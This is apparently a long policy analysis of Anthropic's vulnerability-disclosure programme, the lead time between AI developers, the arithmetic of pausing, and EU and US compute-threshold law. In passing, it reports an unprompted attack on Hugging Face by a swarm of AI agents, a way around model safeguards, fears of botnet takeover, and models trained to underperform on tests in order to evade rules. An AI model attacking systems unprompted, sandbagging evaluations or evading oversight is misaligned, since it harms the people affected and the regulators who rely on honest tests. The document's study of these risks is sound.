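At about the time anyone could download GLM-5.3, only a tenth of the flaws had reached maintainers, and at most 1.6% had a patch. The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% in May to 12% in November. But in that time Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three, so the number of reported flaws without a patch roughly tripled, to 4,458. At three a day, patching them all would take nearly four years even if Anthropic reported no more.

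This overstates the danger somewhat. Anthropic thinks it misses some patches, and it sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, so some will be false alarms. Many of the rest are minor. Garrity found that, among flaws the maintainers had also rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. He works for a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can check his comparison. The security expert Bruce Schneier was more suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called it weird that almost none of the flaws had a patch and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. Anthropic says that publishing a flaw before people have fixed it would help attackers. That seems right, but withholding the details means outsiders have to take much of the programme on trust.

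Companies fixing their own code did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of a separate Anthropic security tool used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this was faster because those companies were repairing their own code, whereas open-source projects usually rely on volunteers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

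Those 2,100 repairs didn't need the restricted model, because Opus 4.7 was on general sale. Open-source projects lacked people to check reports and write patches, so a longer delay would have helped them only slowly, adding about 100 patches a month at the observed rate. Funding maintainers might have given more protection than another month of secrecy. Anthropic does fund some help of this kind through a partnership with the Open Source Security Foundation.

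Users also need time to install a patch. The industry's convention is to keep a flaw secret for 90 days or, if a patch comes sooner, for about 45 days after the patch. A flaw that a partner found on 17 April, and fixed just before the 90 days ran out, would still have been inside those 45 days on 28 August. The ordinary timetable for one flaw therefore used up nearly the whole buffer, before counting people who never install updates.

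The American government also shortened the time defenders had with the best tools. According to Sivesind (2026) in *Alert*, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to disable its newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide, citing a reported way around their safeguards. About two weeks later, the department let roughly 100 vetted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 during the shutdown. A rule that binds only the leading developer can hurt defenders more than attackers if it takes away the defenders' tools while the developers behind the leader carry on.

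Forecasts overestimated how long the buffer would last. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that in April the security executive Alex Stamos put it at "something like six months". Sivesind gives Amodei's estimate, from May, as six to twelve months. GLM-5.3's weights came out a little over three months after Amodei's estimate. Sivesind's claim that the buffer had already ended in June, with GLM-5.2, is too strong, because it rests mainly on one kind of flaw and CAISI found that model about level with Claude Opus 4.6.

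Caution can also spread by imitation. Z.ai's two-week wait before publishing the weights echoed Glasswing, and Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI as saying that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. But two weeks gives defenders very little time, enough for about 45 patches at the open-source rate.

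A Lawfare columnist reaches the opposite conclusion from Glasswing's, arguing that keeping Mythos-level models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone runs one on a desktop computer by tightening security across government and business. For this capability, that had largely come true by September. The delay still helped, because five months of fixes in widely used software protect a lot of people, and tightening security further also takes time.

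### When the danger is the follower's own system

Preparation helps more against people who misuse a model than against a misaligned model, a case Toner excludes from her argument. People have long adapted to dangerous tools, but they have no experience with machines smarter than they are.

Suppose the leader builds a very capable system that reliably does what it should, and a year later a careless company builds an equally capable one that doesn't. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is pessimistic about whether the good systems would protect people from the bad one, as he explains in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do whatever a capable human can.

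His reasons are mostly about the disadvantages defenders face. An out-of-control AGI can use methods that harm everybody, such as starting a pandemic, while defenders have to keep people alive, obey the law and get permission from the many organisations whose systems need protection. Defenders who don't wholly trust their own AGI will also limit what it can do, so it may act more slowly than a system that nobody controls.

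If defence looks that hard, one option is Yudkowsky's "pivotal act", which would stop other developers from building dangerous systems. His deliberately crude example was destroying the world's graphics processors. The leader would have to both make its own system safe and carry out the act before the others catch up. A leader four months ahead that spends four months on safety tests has no time left for the act.

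Paul Christiano, who used to run alignment research on language models at OpenAI, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that no single act has to be decisive. He thinks aligned systems could reduce the danger gradually by producing convincing demonstrations of the risk, taking up opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise use to grow quickly, and speeding up alignment research, which would make safety easier for the next developer. Christiano also objects that a company strong enough to stop everyone else could dictate terms to the world, and that existing states would rightly see it as a threat.

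Byrnes and Christiano disagree mainly about how much damage one bad system can do in a world with many good ones, and about how freely people would let the good ones act. Glasswing was a small test of the second question. The defenders had the world's best model for the job and still fixed very little open-source code in five months, because humans had to check, report and repair everything. That supports Byrnes, although aligned systems much stronger than Mythos Preview might do more of those steps.

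Christiano's point about demonstrations has had a partial test too. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no one had asked them to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he now wants to slow AI progress because of this incident and AI's growing part in building its successors. He fears that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. So the incident helped change the mind of at least one developer's chief executive. But the premise of a careful leader whose system reliably behaves didn't yet hold, since the swarm came from one of the leading companies and Amodei says that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

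### The arithmetic of a pause

A leader can also be cautious by pausing. Suppose it would reach the next dangerous level in month 6 and a follower would reach it four months later, in month 10. If the leader pauses for four months, it arrives in month 10.

If the follower progresses independently, it still arrives in month 10. The pause delays the first arrival by four months but doesn't delay the spread, and it eliminates the lag between the two developers. The leader's own system may be safer, but defenders who needed the leader's model or its warning now get them no earlier than everyone else.

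If the follower only copies what the leader did four months earlier, it arrives in month 14. It catches up during the pause, then has to wait for the leader to do something new. When the leader starts again, the four-month lag returns, and everyone reaches the dangerous level four months later than they would have without the pause.

Real followers are somewhere in between. Let d be the share of the leader's delay that passes on to the follower, P the length of the pause and L the original lag. Then the lag at the next dangerous level is

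L − (1 − d)P

The table applies this to a lag of four months.

| Share of the delay passed on (d) | Six-week delay | Four-month pause | One-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 months | 0 | Follower arrives 8 months earlier than the leader |
| Half | 3.3 months | 2 months | Follower arrives 2 months earlier |
| Three-quarters | 3.6 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| All | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |

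The one-year column probably exaggerates how far a dependent follower would get ahead, since a company that overtakes the leader has nobody left to copy. No one has measured d, but followers learn from the leaders' published methods and may train on their outputs, which suggests that d is well above zero. However, Z.ai attributed GLM-5.3's hacking ability to its own expanded trial-and-error training, which a pause at Anthropic wouldn't have stopped. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese "fast follow" strategy of accepting some lag in computing power and models for about ten years while building up the country's chip industry. A country with that plan has less reason to rush past a leader that stops.

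For the leader's closest rivals, d is probably near zero, because they have their own research staff and as much compute as the leader, or nearly as much. If one company pauses, another therefore takes the lead, and the follower in the open-weight world may then copy that company instead.

The timing of the pause also matters. A leader that stops before training a model gives no one a clear view of what the model could do. Anthropic trained and tested Mythos Preview, announced what it could do and then withheld it, which warned defenders and gave rivals fewer outputs to learn from. The drawback of this approach is that the dangerous model exists, and someone could steal it or it could act on its own. Withholding a trained model seems better against misuse, but stopping before training looks better against loss of control, because that danger may begin inside the company.

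### Amodei's plan for followers

Amodei's essay of September 2026 calls for pacing, which he distinguishes from halting, and doesn't ask Anthropic to pause alone. It sets out three steps. The first, which Anthropic has committed to, is to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law gets in the way. The third is to seek agreements with authoritarian governments, to the extent possible. He believes "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels would greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment.

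An Anthropic co-founder wants to keep the American lead over China while everyone slows down. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. Anthropic takes the same line in its scenarios for 2028, arguing that the task for democracies is largely to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

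These measures should lengthen the lag, but they weaken pacing in one respect. A follower that can't learn from the leader becomes slower and more independent, so d falls and the leader's pauses slow it less. A longer lead is probably worth this drawback. But the lead is a fixed amount of time, and pauses use it up faster when the follower is cut off from the leader.

Amodei's own figures show how little lead time there is to use. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this "very substantial", given that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If the nearest rival is three months behind and doesn't slow down, a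 six-week delay uses up half the lead. The year or two he hopes for is longer than the whole lead over China, so it depends on his second and third steps.

The sequel also proposes a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build its successor. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself. If a 90-day wait delayed the successor by the full 90 days, a developer with a four-month lead over a competitor the law doesn't cover would lose three-quarters of that lead. The delay could be shorter, because people can keep working on the successor without the new model's help. Anthropic has also moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security and fixed more than 18,000 flaws in its own systems, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

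Several critics object to who would do the pacing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that rules aimed only at companies with large legal teams let incumbents write the rules and shut out everyone else. His argument is a fair warning about a badly written law but a weaker defence of followers, because a small company with a dangerous model also poses a risk.

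In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026), who writes about AI and education, says Amodei asserts more than he demonstrates about the danger of a Chinese lead. He asks what it means to lead, on which capabilities and for how long, and how a small advantage on a frontier model would become military domination. If a few months' lead matters less than Amodei thinks, a leader can give up more of it for safety.

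Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks the plan is far too modest. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore thinks an international agreement is probably necessary, and criticizes Part 2 for hardly mentioning one. His group would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

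A pause of this kind can last longer than the lag, because it uses part of the lead to get the follower to slow down too. This raises d by agreement instead of by dependence. Whether China would respond is unknown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected the September proposal and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to curb China's AI development. Both were reacting to an essay that paired slowing down with keeping China behind. Lifland proposes pausing first and then asking, which no government has tried.

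## What a fixed training-compute threshold measures as years pass

Lawmakers who want to inspect or slow dangerous models need a way to identify them, preferably before anyone builds them. In Europe and the United States, they have mostly chosen training compute, with thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, performs at most 312 trillion operations per second, so a developer would need about 10,000 of them running at full speed for a year to reach 10^26.

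A training-compute threshold is a proxy, since computing operations do no harm in themselves. When a government sets the threshold, it may be quite a good proxy for a dangerous capability, for the frontier, or for both. After that, the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls, while the compute used at the frontier rises.

### Why lawmakers count operations

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend the measure by citing three correlations. More training compute lowers a model's loss, so regularly that researchers speak of "scaling laws". Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. All three are imperfect. A skill can appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly, and risk also depends on how many people want to cause harm and how well others can stop them. Heim and Koessler therefore call training compute "a very crude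 proxy" for risk.

Despite its limitations, the main argument for a training-compute threshold is that a regulator can have the figure early, whereas test scores require a model to test. Large training runs cost so much that companies plan them carefully and can estimate the compute in advance. A government can then require protection against theft while the model is still in training.

The figure is also hard to fake. A cloud provider can confirm how much compute a developer used without seeing the model's design or data. A developer could avoid a rule based on test scores by training its model to do badly on the tests, but avoiding a compute threshold is harder, because using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model.

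A compute threshold mostly affects companies that can afford the paperwork. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^26 run costs about $70 million and a 10^25 run about $7 million. They assume a rather low rental price for chips and leave out staff and earlier experiments, so the real cost of developing such a model is higher.

These are good reasons for choosing compute at a particular date. But less compute means a weaker model only "with the same methods", and methods improve every year.

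### The drift

Suppose the first developer to reach a dangerous capability does so with a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest so far. The compute needed to reach that capability then falls 3x or 6x a year, two of the published estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains. The largest run grows 5x a year. The table compares a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a frontier-connected threshold, which is set as a fraction of the largest run to date, here a tenth.

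| Years since the leader | Compute needed, falling 3x a year | Compute needed, falling 6x a year | Fixed line | Largest run | A tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 8.3 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 1.25 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 10^26 | 6.3 × 10^28 | 6.3 × 10^27 |
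| 4 | 6.2 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^29 | 3.1 × 10^28 |

A threshold fixed at 10^26 tracks neither a given capability nor the frontier over time. To keep covering every model with the capability, the government would have to lower the threshold by two-thirds each year, or by five-sixths if efficiency improves 6x a year. To keep covering only models near the frontier, it would have to raise the threshold fivefold each year.

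At first the fixed line is too low for this capability. A developer that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP has to report it, although the model can't yet do the dangerous thing. The line is exactly right at one moment, after about 1.5 years at 3x or 0.9 years at 6x. From then on it is too high, and a developer can reach the capability without crossing it. A line at 10^25 holds for longer, about 3.6 years or 2.2 years. These dates come from the catch-up formula, with the line T in place of the follower's compute (F is still the compute of the first dangerous model and g the yearly gain in efficiency):

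t = ln(F/T) / ln g

Meanwhile, the fixed threshold covers models increasingly far behind the leaders. In the example, 10^26 is a fifth of the largest run at the start, and two years later it is a 125th of the largest run at that time. Someone who looked only at the growing list of covered models might think the rule was getting stricter, just as dangerous models had begun to fall below the threshold.

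A training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP once picked out the leading models, but it now also covers models well behind them because leading developers' training runs exceed 10^26. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler described models between 10^25 and 10^26 as the current frontier and anything above 10^26 as beyond it. They knew of one model available in Europe that its developer had reported as above 10^25, and perhaps a handful of others that outsiders estimated were above it.

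A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run stops covering the capability even sooner than the fixed threshold, although it starts lower. This is because the threshold rises while the compute the capability requires falls. It covers the capability for about ten months if that requirement falls 3x a year and eight months if it falls 6x. After two years, the threshold is 22 times too high at 3x and 90 times too high at 6x. Setting it at a hundredth of the largest run extends the coverage to 1.7 years at 3x or 1.4 years at 6x. The coverage lasts t = ln(1/f) / ln(g·r) years, where f is the threshold as a fraction of the largest run, g is the yearly factor by which the requirement falls, and r is the yearly growth factor of the largest run.

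The table makes the same simplifying assumptions as the catch-up formula. The largest runs could also grow more slowly. If they stopped growing, the frontier-connected line would stay at 5 × 10^25 and cover the capability for 2.1 years if efficiency improves 3x a year. The uncertainty about efficiency matters most. At 16x a year, MIRI's median estimate of how fast followers catch up, the 10^26 line would cover the capability for seven months and the 10^25 line for 1.4 years.

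### What the count leaves out

Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators count only pre-training compute, for three reasons. First, scaling laws describe pre-training, so nobody has a tested rule that links total compute to capability. Second, fine-tuning, or further training of a finished base model, usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the largest share they knew of for a general-purpose model was about 14%. Third, many developers fine-tune the same base model repeatedly, so counting each round would require them to file too many reports.

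They accepted that post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. In the example, a new technique worth 5x would cut the requirement from 5 × 10^26 to 10^26, and one worth 20x would cut it to 2.5 × 10^25. They suggested a regulator could set its threshold about ten times lower to allow for such discoveries. They expected post-training to improve gradually, without letting a model skip several generations of larger training runs.

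This part of their advice is hard to defend now. A count of pre-training compute doesn't distinguish GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2, which shares its base model but is much weaker at building exploits. The roughly tenfold gain from training models to reason would use up the whole safety margin at once. Brundage and colleagues now use pre-training compute as their example of how a proxy can go wrong, because reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and the compute used to run a model have both become more important.

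Counting all training compute would help where developers use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, but it would do little about low-compute fine-tuning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI rules through chips, reports that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of pre-training compute. It also lists distillation and the reuse of existing models as other ways to stay under a threshold.

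A separate problem is that a model below a threshold might match models above it if its user spends much more compute on each answer, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out. The gain is limited because models reach plateaus that take researchers a lot of work to get past. A user who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual compute might get little from most of it. The extra compute also costs money with every use, so it helps an attacker with one valuable target more than a scammer with a million small ones.

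A government could try to count the compute used to run a model toward the threshold, but whether the model was covered would then depend on how people used it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot know this.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, lists cases where the rules she examined don't settle which compute to count. A "mixture of experts" model sends each input to only some parts of its network, and a regulator might count the compute for all the parts or only for those in use. She recommends counting them all. Many products also chain several models together, or average the answers of several, and each model may be under the threshold even if the combination is not. Models also change hands between training stages, so there may be no single developer who knows the total.

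Heim and Koessler think the exact method of counting isn't critical, because the compute used for large runs grows about fourfold a year. That seems right for tracking the frontier, but the method matters more for a fixed threshold. If compute grows threefold a year, two methods that differ by a factor of two disagree by as much as seven or eight months of progress, and a developer near the threshold will choose whichever method puts it below.

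### How many models each line covers

A 2025 forecast gives a rough idea of how many models a regulator would have to deal with. It extrapolated trends from a database of AI models to estimate how many would exceed two fixed training-compute thresholds by the end of 2028. It also estimated how many would meet a frontier-connected threshold, which covers models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far.

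| Line | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, by the end of 2028 | 165 models | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, by the end of 2028 | 81 models | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, in the coming years | 14–16 models | 6–35 |

The last count is stable because the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest stays the same if every developer's compute grows at the same rate. A regulator can therefore plan for its workload under a frontier-connected threshold, whereas under a fixed threshold the workload grows until the regulator has to hire more people or examine each model less closely.

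The forecast can't be checked until the end of 2028, and even then outsiders will have to estimate the compute of many closed models. The forecasters warn that their results depend on which models the database includes. Such databases probably miss small models more often than large ones, so the 10^25 figure is more likely than the 10^26 figure to be too low.

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 only doubles the count, which is a little surprising. Lowering it further would probably increase the count by more, because at Heim and Koessler's prices a 10^24 run costs about $700,000, which many companies and some universities can afford. A regulator that kept lowering its threshold to follow a dangerous capability might therefore have more work than it could handle.

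The count also doesn't show which models the list adds and which it misses. Under the 10^26 line in the example above, every well-made model that the list adds in its fourth year is far past the danger threshold. The list misses the models that have only just reached the threshold, which come from developers with a few million dollars.

### Filter or failed measure

Hooker, a computer scientist, concludes that compute thresholds in their present form are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She objects that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26, and she doubts that anyone could, since researchers have a poor record of predicting which skills appear at which scale. Scaling laws predict loss, but her evidence on particular skills is mixed. Coding ability has grown fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other skills have improved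 erratically.

Her evidence that small models are catching up comes largely from a public leaderboard. Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters, scored below Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion. Aya 23 8B scored above BLOOM, which has 176 billion. These comparisons support the same conclusion as the studies of algorithmic efficiency, but less directly, because parameters measure a model's size rather than its training compute, and a developer can train a small model for a long time.

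She also complained that the thresholds applied to almost no model then in use, so governments were worrying about the future while existing models did harm. That complaint has held up poorly because the leading models have since passed both thresholds, though her objection to a constant number has held up better.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what the thresholds are for. In their scheme, compute is only a first filter. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the government and test the model, and the test results determine which safeguards it needs. If the model turns out to be harmless, the developer can drop the precautions. They compare this to American environmental rules, under which officials carry out a full assessment only if the concentration of a pollutant is above a set level. In general, they argue that the more precise a measure is, the more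 burdensome the duties it can trigger.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) supports them on this point. Registering a model costs a company little and lets the government see much more of what developers are building. Rules that restrict how companies may deploy a model need more careful justification. But until governments can evaluate models well themselves, compute and cost may be the only workable measures.

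The filter argument is convincing about models that cross the line without being dangerous, since their developers lose only some time and money on tests that clear them. But it doesn't help with a dangerous model that stays below the line, because its developer never has to run the tests. Brundage and colleagues' suggestion that expert regulators should be able to grant quick exemptions has the same limit, since an exemption can only remove models from coverage. In the worked example, the threshold's errors change from flagging safe models to missing dangerous ones after 1.5 years at 3x, or less than a year at 6x.

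Hooker may disagree with Heim and Koessler less than it seems. Heim and Koessler accept that thresholds will need to change and want governments to check them at least every couple of months. Their defence depends on this regular updating, whereas Hooker expects the number to go stale. In two months, the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of about 1.2 if the yearly rate is 3x, or 1.35 if it is 6x, which hardly matters. If a legislature leaves its threshold unchanged for two years, the threshold will be off by a factor of 9 or 36.

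A 2023 US executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker notes that one such model, xTrimoPGLM, soon exceeded it by a factor of six without clearly being riskier than earlier models, and that a developer could avoid the threshold by keeping biological data under half of the total. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense for specialised biological tools, because these use roughly a hundredth of the compute of general models, depend more on good data, and have no established scaling laws.

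### Which way to move the line

A training-compute threshold must fall over time to keep covering a known danger. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of efficiency gains as the fastest it would ever need to fall, because defences may also improve, so that a given capability does less harm. How much more slowly it can fall depends on the harm. A threshold meant for hacking can fall more slowly than one meant for known pathogens, which should probably fall at close to the rate of efficiency gains.

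No regulator knows the full rate of efficiency improvement, though. Two years after the first model in the example, a threshold that tracked the capability would be 5.6 × 10^25 operations if efficiency improves 3x a year and about 2 × 10^24 if it improves 16x. A small company would face very different rules under the two. Governments adjust some legal limits automatically. Hooker's example is the American limit on exempt consumer credit, which rises each year with a price index. That works because people accept the official index. Heim and Koessler discuss a similar measure for AI called "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as the operations used in training. They think it could one day become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, but for now they advise against using it in regulation, because researchers don't agree on how to measure it and the calculation could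 expose a company's secret methods.

The falling line also reaches developers with smaller budgets each year. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the first run in the example costs $350 million. If each year algorithms become 3x as efficient and chips do 1.4x as much computation per dollar, the same capability costs about $4.7 million three years later. If algorithms become 6x as efficient each year, it costs about $600,000. Hundreds of start-ups and research groups could then come under rules written for a few very large companies, and officials would have to check all of them. Heim and Koessler describe this as a dilemma, because better algorithms are a reason both to lower the threshold and to raise it. They acknowledge that raising it to spare small developers means society accepts more risk.

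The United States faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of computers above a certain speed and repeatedly raised the limit as faster hardware spread. Each increase made sense for enforcement, since export controls do little when rivals can easily buy the same machines elsewhere. But it didn't make the machines below the new limit less useful for designing weapons. AI regulators will face the same pressure to raise their thresholds, and they could easily assume that models too common to control are no longer dangerous.

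The analogy with supercomputer export limits is imperfect. Those limits kept measuring the same thing, because a supercomputer of a given speed stays that fast. But a model trained with 10^26 FLOP this year can do more than one trained with 10^26 FLOP two years ago, so an unchanged AI threshold permits more capable models every year without any decision to loosen it.

#### Thresholds set by rank

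Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a dynamic one. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures, possibly including compute, and examine the top 5% to 10%. She compares this to the European Union's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and so moves with incomes. One advantage is that officials would always have some models to examine each year, which would build their skills. They could also rank biological models separately from general ones.

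Examining a fixed top percentage of models, ranked by an index, doesn't solve the problem of small models becoming more dangerous and escaping scrutiny. Suppose developers release 400 models in a year and the regulator examines the top 5%, which is 20. If 15 are above a danger threshold and the index ranks them all in the top 20, the regulator catches them all. If 60 of the next year's 400 models are above the threshold, the regulator misses at least 40. An index made of tests for dangerous skills would improve the ranking, but the cut-off would still depend on how many other models there were.

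Hooker gives the legal blood alcohol limit for drivers as an example of a constant that works, because the relationship it describes is stable. A danger threshold is like that limit, since a driver is no safer when others have drunk more. But the training compute needed to reach a given level of danger falls over time, so measuring danger by compute is like using a breathalyser that shows a lower reading each year for the same amount of drink. Regulating only the models with the highest compute wouldn't fix this, just as stopping the 10% of drivers with the highest readings wouldn't fix the breathalyser.

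Definitions based on time have a related weakness, which Brundage and colleagues acknowledge in their own twelve-month window. Such definitions cover very few systems when progress slows and very many during a burst of progress.

#### Starting low

A government can also set the threshold well below the level that worries it. Each tenfold reduction adds about 2.1 years of coverage at 3x or 1.3 years at 6x. In the example, a threshold of 10^24 would cover the capability for 5.7 years at 3x and 3.5 years at 6x, but it would also cover a great many harmless models in the early years.

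A lower compute threshold can apply to some actions and not others. A developer could publish the weights of a model trained with just under 10^26 operations, and someone else could train it further until the total passed the threshold. One proposed remedy is to put minimal conditions on publishing the weights of any model within a factor of ten or a hundred of the threshold, while leaving its private use unrestricted. This fits the danger fairly well, because published weights can't be recalled when better post-training methods arrive. But the conditions would have applied to some models long before they became dangerous, and developers of open-weight models would object to that with some justification.

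MIRI went much further in the treaty it drafted in 2025, which sets its thresholds far below the largest training runs. The treaty is meant to stop the development of AI that could escape human control, so MIRI accepts that it would also cover harmless models. Covering them is much harder to justify for a regulator that only wants developers to run some tests. Even a very low threshold stays low enough only while efficiency improves slowly. If efficiency improved 16x a year, the 10^24 threshold in the example would be low enough for only 2.2 years.

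## How European and American law define the models they cover

The legal test in the European Union's AI Act compares a model with other models. The Act also sets a fixed training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which mainly determines who has to produce evidence about whether a model meets the test. Laws in California, New York and Illinois don't use this comparison and instead rely on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the size of the developer, or both.

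### The words of the European test

The EU AI Act places some duties on the provider of any general-purpose AI model and heavier ones on the provider of a model "with systemic risk". A provider is roughly a company that develops a model and puts it on the European market. Article 3 defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to" a model's "high-impact capabilities" and has a significant effect on the European market, through the model's reach or through harm to things such as public health and safety. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models.

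The definition therefore includes harm, but it sets the required level of capability relative to other models. The Act names no specific task that a model must be able to do, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen.

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, as judged by benchmarks and other technical tools, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities unless the provider shows otherwise.

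The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change these rules. The Commission's online text, as of 27 July, marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and none are in Articles 51 or 52. The threshold could still change without a new law, because Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it by delegated act, a kind of secondary rule, when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art".

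Because "most advanced models" is plural, a model need not be the best to qualify, but the Act gives no size for the group. Thirteen months after GPT-5's release, about forty models had passed it on Epoch AI's index, so it would have been outside a group of twenty but still inside a group of fifty. The definition also leaves open whether a model has to match the leaders overall or only in one field. GLM-5.3 was about level with Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits but well behind the best models at complete attacks, so a lawyer could argue either that it qualifies or that it doesn't.

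### What "recorded" allows

The word "recorded" in the EU AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities matters most to developers behind the frontier, because it might let a regulator compare a new model with old ones. If the capabilities that testers recorded in the best models of 2026 stay on the record, a model that matches them in 2028 still has high-impact capabilities, and the test becomes a fixed threshold.

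This reading works only with a starting date. Without one, a model that matched the leading models of 2020 would qualify, and so would almost every model on sale. A court could pick August 2024, when the Act entered into force, but nothing in the definition points to that date.

In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects the level that counts as high-impact to change over time and "does not consider it to refer to a fixed level of capabilities". It compares a model with the most advanced ones when the provider notifies the Commission. The duty to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art supports this reading.

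The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, the moving reading seems stronger. The word "recorded" probably lets the Commission compare a model with the most advanced ones that have published test results, even if a newer model has just come out. That would allow a lag of a few months, but not two years.

Careful measurement would not turn the test into a danger threshold either. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), written for the Commission's research service but not its official position, suggests combining several benchmarks into one score. It uses principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted mix of tests on which models differ most. With four benchmarks and more than thirty models, the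 weights are 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval. A model's score is the weighted sum of its results, each written as a fraction between 0 and 1, minus 5.25. A regulator picks a reference model and uses its score as the cut-off. The paper's example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. A model that got about 61% on all four tests would match it.

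Hobbhahn and colleagues want an update every six months so that the cut-off follows the leading group, and they accept that some models would then fall out of the class. In theory the cut-off could also come down, which they call counter-intuitive because models keep improving. If the regulator kept GPT-4o as the reference permanently, the cut-off would instead be a fixed level of general ability.

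The tests cover general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. None measures whether a model can build an exploit or help make a weapon, so a model that is unusually good at one dangerous skill could score below the reference. The proposal is meant to measure what the Act defines, so this isn't a fault in it.

### A dangerous follower above the line

Suppose that in late 2028, with the law unchanged, a company releases a model in Europe called Alder, which was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Alder can do everything that GPT-6 Astra could do in September 2026, including the hacking that put Astra at OpenAI's Critical level, and many organisations still run software that it can break into. The best models are two years ahead of it.

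Under *Article 52*, Alder's provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 floating-point operations. This deadline will often fall before training ends. The provider can argue in the notification that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics".

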